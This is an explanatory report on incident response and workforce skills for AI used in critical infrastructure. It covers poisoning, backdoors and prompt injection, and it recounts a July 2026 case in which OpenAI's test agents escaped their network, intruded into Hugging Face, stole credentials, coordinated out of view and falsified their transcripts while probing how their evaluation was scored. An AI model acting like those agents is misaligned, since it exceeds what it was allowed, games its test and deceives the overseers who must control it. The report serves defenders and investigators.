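# Workforce and tooling gaps in security operations and incident response for AI in critical infrastructure

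## What is being protected, and who responds when it fails?

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long: power, water, transport, communications, health care and finance. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research literature from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, counts a system as critical if an outage would significantly affect public safety, economic stability, national security or essential services. The organisation that runs such a service is the infrastructure operator, or operator for short. The people at the controls are its control-room staff.

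An operator has office computers, which handle email, billing, payroll and customer records, and operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment such as valves, breakers and turbines. Operators now use AI in both, and the question is whether their security teams can detect, investigate and contain the problem when that AI fails or an attacker compromises it.

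When an attacker gets into an office server, the security team can disconnect it, wipe it and restore it from a backup, and staff lose some hours of work. Security teams can do very little of this in a plant. A waterworks has to keep its pumps running during the investigation. If a generator drops out at a bad moment, other generators have to carry its load. If someone restarts a controller partway through a process, the process will have changed by the time the controller is running again. Thapa and colleagues list the constraints common across the sectors: continuous operation, short windows for testing, old equipment, suppliers who reveal little about their products, and low tolerance for false alarms. Faults in operational technology (OT) can also injure people, because OT runs dams, wastewater treatment and road traffic. For this reason, the joint guidance on AI in OT from CISA and ASD's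 ACSC, the cyber security agencies of the United States and Australia, uses "safety" to mean only physical safety.

The security operations centre (SOC) is the team, in-house or hired, that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and starts the response. It relies on telemetry, the records that systems produce of their own activity, such as logins. A SOC analyst can usually disconnect an infected laptop without asking anyone, but control-room staff and engineers decide whether to open a breaker or stop a pump, because they know what the process will do next. Many operators buy their AI, in which case the company that built or hosts it (the AI provider) holds part of the evidence and most of the means of repair. A playbook is a written procedure for one type of incident that sets out in advance which of these people does what, in which order and on whose authority.

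### Where AI sits in a plant

A model is a program that derives its behaviour from data. In machine learning, software trains the model by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples. A predictive model takes in readings and returns a number or a category, such as the chance that a generator will fail within 30 days. A language model takes in text and generates text. Its engineers usually build some randomness into the output, so the same question can get different answers, which makes faults harder to reproduce.

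Products that use language models often have other parts. A retrieval source is a document store or database that the system searches when composing an answer, such as a library of maintenance manuals. Someone who alters a manual can change the answer without modifying the model. An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, such as querying a database, opening a work order or changing a setting.

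CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote their guidance with seven other bodies: the AI security centre of the US National Security Agency, the FBI, and the cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It mainly covers machine learning, language models and agents in OT, though the agencies think much of the advice also applies to the traditional statistical modelling and fixed control logic that plants have used for decades. In four principles, the agencies ask operators to understand AI and its risks, check that a given OT task needs AI, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight, which includes covering AI in incident response plans.

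The agencies map uses of AI onto the Purdue model, a long-established way of sorting a plant's computers by their distance from the physical process.

| Purdue level | What sits there | AI uses the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training predictive models and for spotting large deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers and remote terminal units, which regulate a single process or line | Small pre-trained models that detect local anomalies, balance loads or help hold a known safe state |
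| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control systems and the screens that staff work from | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems and historians (databases of past process data) | Forecasts of maintenance needs; recommendations to support staff decisions |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Ordinary IT | Agents and language models that improve workflows; joint analysis of OT and IT data to find anomalies and threats |

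The agencies observe that predictive models are typically found at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Most public discussion of AI security concerns chatbots and agents, but watching a chatbot for hostile instructions does little to prepare a SOC to monitor a vibration model at level 3, whose inputs and outputs are all numbers. The SOC needs a process engineer to tell it whether a number is wrong.

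The agencies warn that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because they can fabricate plausible answers. Their table lists both established and potential uses of AI, so it shows where AI can be used but not how widely it is used.

### The incident response life cycle

Incident response means detecting, analysing, containing and recovering from a security incident, and learning from it. The standard American reference is a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now in its third revision. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) starts by distinguishing events from incidents. An event is anything observable that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt or a software update. An incident is an occurrence that, without lawful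 authority, jeopardises or is about to jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, or that breaks the law or security rules. The guide's examples of incidents include an intruder stealing credentials from a business network and using them to order industrial control systems to shut down, and an attacker compromising a supplier's software before it ships to customers.

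The previous revision, from 2012, presented incident response as a cycle. A team prepared, detected and analysed an incident, contained it and recovered, held a review, and used the lessons to prepare for the next one. This worked when incidents were fairly rare and narrow and a separate team could close most of them within a day or two. Nelson and colleagues dropped the cycle because incidents are now frequent, recovery often takes weeks or months, and lessons are too useful to hold back until the end.

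The new model uses the six functions of NIST's general cybersecurity framework. Three of them are preparation, and they go on all the time whether or not anything is wrong:

- Govern: set the strategy, expectations and policy for cyber risk.
- Identify: understand the organisation's current risks, which requires knowing what systems it has.
- Protect: put safeguards in place.

The other three make up the response itself:

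- Detect: find and analyse possible attacks and compromises.
- Respond: act on a detected incident.
- Recover: restore the affected assets and operations.

Lessons from an incident go back into all of this as they emerge.

The NIST guide's definition of an incident fits an attack on a model well enough, but it fits poorly when a model loses accuracy without being attacked, which is one of several ways AI incidents differ from ordinary ones. The third revision also deliberately leaves out detailed instructions because, as Nelson and colleagues explain, the details of response change too often and vary too much between technologies for one static document to hold them. An operator therefore gets a sound framework from NIST but has to find or write the specific steps, such as how to take a suspect model out of service while the plant keeps running.

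### How far operators have adopted AI

A SOC cannot monitor a model it does not know about, so every other function depends on Identify. Even regulators lack complete inventories of the AI in use. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports that on 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission opened an audit of how the state's gas, water and electric utilities use AI. The commission gave them 60 days to file a complete inventory of their AI uses, along with their policies and procedures, according to *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of Utility Dive's coverage. The utilities must then report twice a year, and The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) describes the move as one of the first of its kind in the country.

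The publicly known uses of AI by New York utilities are modest, and none of them opens a breaker by itself. Utilities there use AI to predict outages and electricity use. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspection, mapping and early detection of equipment problems. The New York Power Authority analyses drone data to manage vegetation, and National Grid has a system that helps free up grid capacity for large customers.

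Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper published on 3 December 2026, that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, and that adoption is outrunning the safeguards. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats that they have struggled with ever since. Their comparison, which follows a year of study, is a warning about where adoption is heading and does not show an operator how its peers stand today.

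The most specific testimony on AI that acts directly on physical processes comes from Robert Lee, chief executive of Dragos, which sells security monitoring for OT. In Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), written after the January meeting at Davos, Lee says that plants have used machine learning for years in modelling and weather forecasting while humans kept direct control of critical decisions. Early adopters, Lee reports, are now putting AI into the control loop, with "some early deployments" of agents that make decisions in places such as battery, solar and wind farms. In September, Lee (2026) still wrote of early adopters, and of others "exploring" agents, in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*. Lee also reports that too many organisations cannot establish what went wrong after an OT incident of any kind,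 because they record too little. Dragos has a commercial interest in that message, and Lee does not say how many sites are involved. But "early" is probably a fair description, because Dragos has customers across the industry, which puts it in a good position to see first deployments, and as a vendor it is unlikely to understate them.

The headline figures in official surveys count any use of AI anywhere in a business, so they don't show how many firms use it to run critical infrastructure. A utility with a chatbot in its billing department counts the same as one with a model inside a turbine controller. Between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* includes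 a national breakdown by sector, in which transportation is among the lowest adopters, far behind information, professional services, education and finance. In the European Union, 20.0% of firms used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, with relatively high adoption among electricity and utility companies, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal.

Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry association, draws on five sector reviews by organisations with different regulators and threats. All five found that AI adoption was moving faster than governance. In one sector, this was true even of a mature, well-funded programme with review boards and a single platform for deploying AI. Another sector reported four decades of AI use, though such figures depend heavily on what counts as AI. New York's definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions,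 recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by humans, which is broad enough to include a decades-old load forecast.

The evidence suggests that AI is already familiar in operators' offices and planning departments but still uncommon, though spreading, in the control loop. The claim about the control loop rests largely on one vendor's statements.

### Missing expertise and immature tools

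Thapa and colleagues attribute problems in incident response to shortages of expertise and mature tools. Security teams often do not know how to detect an attack on a model, interpret its outputs or audit its supply chain. The tools are also at an early stage, including AI bills of materials (AIBOMs, machine-readable inventories of the models, datasets, software and suppliers in an AI system), frameworks that help detect attacks on models, and playbooks for AI incidents. The reviewers call this combination of expertise and tools "response capacity". In their view, it also serves as prevention, because an operator with a poor inventory and unclear lines of authority is easier to compromise.

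Response capacity is the last of five dimensions in their framework, and one of their scenarios shows how the five connect. A company that runs a transmission grid buys an AI assistant to help with incident triage, maintenance planning and operational decisions. The assistant reads engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout and supplier advisories. An attacker, perhaps also using AI (the first dimension, capability emergence), falsifies one of those sources upstream (infiltration pathways). The assistant then recommends an unsafe switching step that looks like normal procedure, and a tired control-room worker accepts it (control authority). Other tools reuse the same false information, and neighbouring systems come under stress (cross-system propagation). Diagnosis is slow because the grid company and the supplier each have reason to think the other should find the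 fault, and nobody has a playbook for it (response capacity). The attacker has not broken into any controllers. The bad advice passed from the business network to a breaker through a person, and the boundary between Purdue levels did not stop it.

The scenario is hypothetical, and the review behind it synthesizes existing work. The reviewers searched academic databases and government and company reports, mainly from January 2015 to January 2026, and kept 226 of the 250 records they screened. They wrote ten questions ("probes") for each of the five dimensions, marked which of the 50 each source helped to answer, and then merged them into 21 categories. They counted 157 sources on capability emergence, 65 on infiltration, 40 on control authority, 35 on response capacity and 23 on propagation, with some sources counted more than once.

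Thapa and colleagues warn against reading those figures as a ranking of dangers. The counts measure how well the public literature covers a topic, not how often incidents occur or how much each dimension matters in practice. The reviewers add that their coding involved judgement and that a framework fixed in advance may favour whatever fits it. The support for the two shortages is also thinner than the size of the collection suggests. In their discussion of response capacity, the reviewers cite two works for the missing expertise and one for the immature tools. Surveys of security staff test the claim about missing expertise more directly.

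The review also has a gap in subject matter. It focuses on "frontier AI", meaning large general-purpose models and agents, and its main search terms reflect that focus. Those systems are typical of levels 4 and 5. The predictive models that the nine agencies find at levels 0 to 3, closest to the valves and breakers, are only marginally within its scope.

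## How does an incident in an AI system differ from an ordinary cyber incident?

An AI incident is an event that harms or threatens the service because someone attacked or manipulated an AI system, or because the system failed internally. Unlike NIST's definition, this one does not require an attacker.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS Open, published its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* in 2025. The framework groups AI incidents by the part of the system they affect: the data, the model, the deployment (the prompts, documents and tools around the model) or the underlying computing infrastructure. The examples in the last column of the table below are hypothetical.

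| Part hit | Incidents CoSAI lists | What it could look like at an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Data poisoning (tampering with training data or retrieval sources to change what the system does), data leaks, falsified inputs | An intruder edits the historian, and a maintenance model learns to treat an overheating bearing as normal |
| Model | Theft of the model, recovery of private training data from its answers, hidden backdoors, inputs crafted to fool it | A leak-detection model from a compromised supplier raises no alarm whenever one flow meter reports a particular value |
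| Deployment | Prompt injection (text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions), jailbreaks, agents that take unexpected actions | A hidden line in a supplier's bulletin makes a maintenance agent close open safety work orders |
| Infrastructure | Intrusion into the servers, overloading of the service, flaws in software libraries | An attacker floods the service that hosts an outage-prediction model during a storm, and the forecasts stop |

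CoSAI's fifth category, user interaction, covers harm from what people ask of a model or do with its output. Much of it concerns attackers who use AI to write malware or phishing emails, which has little to do with the AI an operator runs.

CoSAI's five categories can overlap. An intruder who uses a stolen password to edit training data causes both an infrastructure incident and a data incident. The categories also don't list model drift, the loss of accuracy when live data departs from a model's training data, and have no obvious place for it. CoSAI mentions drift in its executive summary, under performance failures. CoSAI wrote its response plan for language models, retrieval systems and agents, so an operator can apply the categories to a predictive model on a turbine but will have to adapt the procedures.

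### Wrong answers from a healthy system

When ransomware hits a billing server, staff notice because the server stops working, but a poisoned maintenance model keeps running. Its server responds on time, its users have valid passwords, and a virus scan finds nothing. The only symptom may be that bearings fail after the model rated them as sound.

A model's confidence score is a poor guide to whether the model is working properly. According to CoSAI, very low confidence can mean either that the model is uncertain or that someone is interfering with it, while unusually high confidence on a manipulated input can be a sign of successful evasion. The SOC therefore needs an independent source to check the model against. In a water network, for example, engineers can roughly estimate leakage without the model by subtracting metered deliveries and the change in storage from the inflow.

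Language models are also hard to test after an incident. An investigator of an ordinary intrusion can often run the malicious file in a laboratory and watch it do the same thing again. A language model's answers vary from run to run, which is why CoSAI wants investigators to have the raw output from the day of the incident. A clean rerun proves little. If a planted instruction takes effect in one run out of 20, a team that does 20 independent test runs has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of missing it, and would need 59 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. The same arithmetic applies to testing a repair. Predictive models usually return the same number for the same readings, so replaying an incident works better with them, provided the operator has kept the readings and the exact version of the model.

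### Fault or attack?

Suppose a utility's demand forecast starts to come in 6% low every evening. The cause may be drift, because a large data centre has joined the network, or a failed meter. An intruder may be lowering the readings before they reach the model, or the AI provider may have switched to a new version overnight. The SOC sees the same curve in every case. CoSAI likewise notes in its monitoring advice that a significant shift in a model's inputs or outputs can indicate poisoning or just a change in the environment.

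The remedies for an attack and an ordinary fault conflict, so a wrong guess about the cause can do harm. Data scientists usually correct drift by retraining the model on recent data, but if an intruder has falsified that data, retraining builds the errors into the model. A technician who replaces a suspect meter may discard evidence of tampering. Yet a plant with little tolerance for false alarms can't treat every bad forecast as an attack.

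Responders can narrow down the cause by checking the readings against an independent meter and by running the previous version of the model on the same inputs. If the old version gets the forecast right, they have reason to suspect the update. If both versions fail on readings that the independent meter confirms, drift is the more likely explanation, although poisoning that predates both versions would look the same. These checks require an engineer who knows the grid, someone who can run the old model, and an archive that still contains it. Control room operators have to decide whether to rely on tonight's forecast, probably before anyone knows the cause.

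### Evidence in unfamiliar places

Investigators of an ordinary intrusion work from disks, memory, network traffic and login records. For an AI system, they also need the prompts, the documents it retrieved, the tools it called and the version of the model that was running. Some of this evidence disappears during containment. Clearing an assistant's memory may stop an attack but also erase the instructions behind it. CoSAI therefore advises teams to take forensic copies first, including the state of the document index and the model's weights (its internal numbers).

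The operator may be unable to make those copies. CoSAI makes providers responsible for the model's robustness, its built-in guardrails and the servers it runs on, and customers responsible for prompts, filtering in their own applications and incident detection. An operator that buys its AI as a service must therefore detect an incident itself, while another company holds the weights, the version history and some of the logs that would explain it.

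### Detection-to-containment latency

Detection-to-containment latency is the time from the start of unsafe AI behaviour to confirmation that someone has contained it. Thapa and colleagues list it first among five criteria for judging AI in critical infrastructure; the others are explainability, resistance to attack, control of supply-chain risk, and incident response. Despite its name, the measure includes the time before detection, so if a detector misses the problem for a week, that week counts.

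The total is the sum of five delays. The times below are invented, for a model that sets chemical dosing at a waterworks.

| Stage | Ends when | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | An alert goes off | 2 seconds |
| Triage | Someone establishes that the model is misbehaving | 45 minutes |
| Decision | A person with the authority orders it out of service | 30 minutes |
| Action | Staff or the provider carry out the order | 10 minutes |
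| Confirmation | Engineers check that the dosing is right again | 20 minutes |

If the treated water leaves the site after an hour, this operator is 45 minutes too late, even with a very fast detector. A detector ten times as fast would save less than two seconds. A cruder detector that took five minutes but triggered an automatic fallback (a return to conventional automation or manual operation) would do far better, although each false alarm would interrupt the process. The deadline depends on the physical process, so a delay that is acceptable for a billing assistant may be too long for a pump.

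### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Hugging Face had to respond to an AI-driven attack on its servers, while OpenAI had to respond to a failure of its own AI system. Neither company runs an essential service, and the accounts of the incident mention no industrial equipment. The case is still useful because both companies have described their response, with dates and often clock times, and outside investigators have separately examined what the agents did.

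Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. The company uses a language model to sort alerts from its security tools, and according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, it detected the intrusion by correlating several signals. But *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later timeline by the IT company noze, reports that several layers of security tools produced signals that Hugging Face did not connect or prioritise highly enough while the attack was under way. SANS, a security training organisation, adds that the early probes each fell below the threshold for escalation. These accounts are consistent if the correlation worked but came late.

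According to OpenAI's chronology, the first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's internal data occurred at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The last agent action that Hugging Face recovered came about 58 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after its security team had cut network access. By noze's count, the agents carried out 7,677 actions on the Saturday alone, or more than five a minute. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

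In the attack on Hugging Face, the best evidence was on an outside computer that the agents had taken over and worked from. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives a technical timeline, and the summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) explains how the company's staff pieced the events together. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the outside computer and matched them with its own platform logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions. The agents had also scrambled much of their traffic, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that decoding later revealed, according to noze. SANS describes records full of the agents' monologues and of test code that resembled malware.

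Hugging Face used AI to work through this material in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests to analyse the attack commands because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own computers. Any SOC that expects to use AI in an investigation should check beforehand that its chosen model will analyse attack material.

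OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. Its technical report describes an alert on 27 June about unusual scanning inside its research network. Responders correctly traced the scanning to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using an internal software service as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The service crashed on 4 July, and the next day responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents reached the public internet. Incident response leaders had not yet understood how significant the communication between the agents was.

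On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged odd account activity inside OpenAI. The agents read 956 stored secrets between that alert and 17:37, when responders began to stop the evaluation runs. On 20 July, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) made the connection public on 21 July.

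The agents reached the internet on 8 July, and the first move to stop the runs came 11 days and 17 hours later, on 19 July. The time between the alert and that move, which a security team might report as its response time, was 2% of that period. OpenAI then took further days to contain the incident. It had shut down the model family's known workloads by 23 July, stopped training and using the main model on 25 July, and shut down one more version from the family on 29 July.

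Both companies needed outside help. OpenAI worked with JFrog to reproduce and fix the flaws in JFrog's software service, and had the security company CrowdStrike check its findings. OpenAI also contacted the owners of other services whose accounts its agents had used. Hugging Face hired forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

OpenAI let in two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, to investigate independently. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, 44 days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, most of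 which they received only for the last visit.

Even with this unusual access, the investigators had to estimate when each action happened, because the transcripts gave no times for single actions. Over 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, because the agents had been practising ways to disguise their commands. METR found these attempts small and easy to spot but could not rule out better-disguised ones. There was also far too much material to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. They warn that these agents made mistakes, some of which probably remain.

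Transcripts of the agents' reasoning changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. METR, which could read the transcripts, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI held the transcripts, and Hugging Face could not have obtained them from its own logs. An operator whose AI agent starts to misbehave would depend on its provider in the same way if the provider kept the agent's reasoning to itself. Without that reasoning, the operator would find it harder to predict what the agent might try next.

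### Are these ordinary incidents after all?

Some security engineers see little new in such incidents. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the July case a failure of security operations. OpenAI put agents into separate compartments but gave them all access to one shared component with a network connection. Horatau says security engineers have known about this kind of mistake for more than 30 years. noze likewise blames ordinary misconfigurations of accounts and keys for making the break-in serious. Hugging Face used familiar remedies, rebuilding machines, replacing credentials and closing the paths the agents had used. OpenAI says that groups of attacking agents do not change the basic principles of intrusion, though they make attackers far more capable.

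Existing incident response plans cover much of the work, especially for incidents in CoSAI's infrastructure category. If someone breaks into the server that hosts a forecasting model, the existing plan covers nearly everything, and the team only has to remember to check the model too. CoSAI takes a similar approach, following NIST's six functions and leaving ordinary incident response to the existing guides. An operator would do better to extend its current plan than to write a separate one for AI that the night shift doesn't know.

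But the small-additions view does not explain the decision of 27 June, because the ordinary process worked that day. A tool raised an alert, and the staff investigated and found the source. They let the run continue, probably because the activity came from an evaluation that OpenAI had started itself. Security teams are used to asking whether an account has permission to be where it is, which helps little when an authorised agent pursues its task in an unacceptable way.

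OpenAI is adding a protocol to its existing AI safety response plan. The protocol will set out which agent behaviours require escalation, such as attempts to get round a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents, and who may pause the activity, isolate systems, inform others and approve a restart. Extending an existing plan is consistent with Horatau's argument, but the addition is substantial because someone has to decide in advance what counts as misbehaviour by software that holds valid credentials.

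Ordinary incident response plans are least suited to data and model incidents. A team can clean every server and reset every password and still have a poisoned model, and last week's backup won't help if the tampering is a month old. For a vibration model at a power station, the plan has to specify a version of the model that the team still trusts, an engineer who can tell whether its output makes sense, and how the station will run without the model in the meantime.

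## Which skills do security teams lack for monitoring and responding to AI systems?

Investigating a suspect model takes knowledge of attackers, statistics and the plant. A large operator probably employs people with each kind of knowledge, but they work in different departments and may never have handled an incident together. Thapa and colleagues found security teams short of AI expertise but do not say which profession should do which task. The table below assigns each task to the people whose usual work is closest to it, based on judgement rather than survey results.

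| Task | Who normally has the skill | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise manipulated inputs | SOC analysts for text and files, control engineers for sensor readings | Staff take a false reading for a real change in the process, or an agent obeys a planted instruction that nobody noticed |
| Read a model's outputs and drift measures | Data scientists | The SOC chases normal variation and misses a model that has stopped working |
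| Reconstruct an agent's actions | SOC analysts, with a machine-learning engineer | The team revokes a password but leaves the document that misled the agent |
| Audit a model's origin | Machine-learning engineers, with the staff who vet software suppliers | The team reinstalls the same compromised model |
| Validate a restored model | Data scientists and control engineers | A model passes its tests and then fails in the rare case that matters |
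| Judge the physical consequences | Control engineers and control-room staff | Containment does more damage than the original fault |

### What each task involves

SOC analysts already spend much of their time on phishing, in which an outsider uses text to get a reader to do something harmful. Prompt injection is similar enough that they can learn to spot it fairly quickly. False sensor readings are harder for them to spot because a false number looks like a true one. A control engineer can check a reading against physics. A typical centrifugal pump running at a fixed speed draws more power as its flow rises, so if the flow meter shows 20% more water and the motor current has not changed, one of the instruments is probably wrong. The engineer still needs the SOC to find out whether someone tampered with the instrument.

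Staff who read drift measures have to know what each one misses. A common measure, the population stability index, sorts readings into bands and compares the share in each band now with the share in the training data. For each band, the analyst subtracts the old share from the new one and multiplies the difference by the natural logarithm of new divided by old, then adds up the results. Suppose 50% of a meter's readings were low, 30% medium and 20% high during training, and this week the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. The index is then 0.24, just under the 0.25 that many data scientists treat as a major shift. But if an intruder swapped the night readings with the day readings, every share would stay the same, so the index would be zero even though the demand forecast could be badly wrong.

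Alarms from a predictive model need similar care. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask operators to understand how a system's false positives compare with the base rate of true positives. Suppose a model checks 1,000 bearings a month, two of which are failing. It catches 90% of failing bearings and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. Staff will see about 12 alarms a month, and on average fewer than two will be genuine. If an attacker then makes the model miss every failing bearing, staff will still see about 10 alarms, and anyone tracking only the number of alarms would probably not notice the change. A data scientist would know to compare the alarms with what the maintenance crew found when it inspected the bearings.

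Reconstructing what an AI agent did is closer to ordinary forensic work. If a maintenance agent has closed safety work orders, a SOC analyst can pull its logins and commands and put them in order. To explain why the agent did this using a valid account, someone must establish which documents the model had retrieved, which results its tools had returned and which earlier notes it had kept at each step. A machine-learning engineer knows where to look for these. The engineer should also know that an agent's written reasoning is useful evidence but can be wrong or, as METR found at OpenAI, partly falsified.

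To audit a model's origin, an engineer establishes who built it, which base model and data they used, who can update it, and whether the installed file is the one the supplier released. The last check usually relies on a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash offers no protection if an attacker poisoned the model before its release. Thapa and colleagues point out that provenance checks in general establish where a component came from and that it is intact, but not that it behaves safely in a plant. Someone therefore also has to test how the model behaves.

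Before a suspect model goes back into service, someone has to show that it works. For new AI, CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend testing first on equipment built for that purpose, then on more realistic systems, including real controllers connected to a simulation, before using the AI in production. The same sequence suits a restored model, though the plant has to run without it during testing. Passing a small test is weak evidence that the model works. Suppose the archive holds readings from 10 past generator failures and the restored model catches all 10. A model that catches only 74% of failures would still do that about one time in 20. A data scientist can calculate this, but a control engineer has to identify the most worrying untested conditions, such as a cold start or a storm.

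Judging the physical consequences of a response is the skill a SOC is least likely to have. When an analyst disconnects a server that sets valve positions, the valves may stay where they are, move to a preset position or close, depending on how engineers configured them. A valve that closes too fast on a long water main can cause a pressure surge that bursts the pipe.

Existing security staff could probably learn to reconstruct an agent's actions and audit a model's origin, since both build on work they already do. The statistical tasks are further from their training. A general course cannot teach the physical consequences, because they differ from plant to plant.

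### Skills that plant staff need, and may lose

The nine-agency joint guidance on AI in operational technology focuses more on plant staff than on the security operations center. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that plant staff may misread an AI system's output and take the wrong action, and may lack the expertise to manage or troubleshoot the system when it malfunctions. False alarms make this worse by distracting control-room staff and adding to their mental load.

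The agencies also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Staff get less practice when the AI works reliably, so a plant whose model has run without trouble for five years could be the least prepared to operate manually. The agencies do not measure how quickly these skills fade.

They propose three remedies. Operators should train OT teams in the basics of AI and in threat modelling (working out how an attacker might harm a system), so that staff can check the AI's outputs and know what to do if one is invalid. Operators should also write clear standard procedures for normal running, interventions and incidents, and ask for AI outputs that come with an explanation of how the system reached them.

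The most practical advice here is to teach staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature or vibration gauge, a voltage reading or their own senses. A technician can put a handheld vibration meter on a pump without knowing anything about the model. But this only works for output about current conditions. If a model predicts that a generator will fail within 30 days, a normal reading today doesn't show that the prediction is wrong.

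Explanations from the AI itself are less certain to help. In the same guidance, the agencies call it an open question whether tools for explaining AI would be adequate for OT. Thapa and colleagues set the useful standard that an explanation should help staff decide, in the time they have, whether to trust a recommendation, escalate it, override it or fall back. A list of the 20 variables that most influenced a forecast would probably not meet that standard during an overnight incident.

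*CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports on the SANS 2026 survey of industrial control systems, which had 696 respondents. Only 15% said their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without central control systems, while 34% said they were partly capable and 40% did not know. SANS also asked a smaller group of security chiefs whether their plants would keep running if attackers compromised all their IT. All who answered said yes, and 62% expected to get by temporarily on manual controls.

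That 40% is hard to interpret because Zorz describes the 696 as the people who would run the manual controls, whereas Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, calls them IT and security professionals. If Muncaster is right, many of them may not work in the control room and so may not know whether the plant can run by hand. Even so, it would be a bad sign if incident responders didn't know this.

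The survey question also describes a harder situation than most AI incidents. An operator that switches off a forecasting model still has its ordinary control systems, so presumably far more than 15% could manage without it. The survey is a better guide to what happens when AI and conventional automation fail together.

### What the workforce surveys measure

Surveys of the security workforce tend to mix up three things: skill in using AI for defence, such as having a language model sort alerts; skill in securing AI, such as noticing that someone has poisoned a maintenance model; and a general shortage of security staff or skills. Someone can be very good at using a chatbot to summarise logs without knowing how to investigate a compromised model.

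*The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026), by the SANS Institute and its certification body GIAC, comes closest to covering skill in securing AI. It draws on 947 respondents worldwide. 72% were security leaders or managers, 16% worked in human resources or training, and 12% did both, so the answers mostly reflect what managers think of their teams.

In the best-known survey result, from SANS, 60% of respondents said that a skills gap in their current team was a greater challenge than being unable to hire enough people, and 40% said the reverse. SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) announced this as 60% of organisations saying that their teams lack the right skills to defend against today's threats. The survey question cannot support that claim, because a manager with no vacancies and one small skills gap would have had to pick skills. When SANS asked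 how large the gap was, 19% reported none, 33% a minor one, 35% a moderate one and 13% an extreme one. None of these questions was specifically about AI. SANS also sells security training, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

The questions on AI are more useful but still vague. According to the SANS Institute, the AI skills organisations most need are governance, risk and compliance, followed by data security for AI, securing AI systems, and threat detection that uses AI. The first three concern the organisation's own AI, and the last concerns using AI for defence. The list does not include investigating AI incidents, although some respondents may have counted that as part of securing AI systems.

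SANS also asked, "Does your organization provide AI security training?" Only 38% of respondents said their organisation offered comprehensive training (20% to all staff and 18% to the security team alone), while 54% had an AI security policy. Respondents could interpret "AI security training" differently. Some would count a half-hour video telling staff not to paste customer records into a chatbot, which would not help an analyst work out why a model is giving odd results. The share of organisations that have prepared anyone to respond to an AI incident is therefore probably well below 38%.

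Employers are creating AI security jobs. In the SANS survey, 34% had created or filled a post for an AI or machine-learning security specialist, 32% for an AI security engineer and 23% for someone who tests AI by attacking it. SANS says these are percentages of organisations that were adding roles, but 28% of the same group answered "none", so it is unclear which organisations the figures cover.

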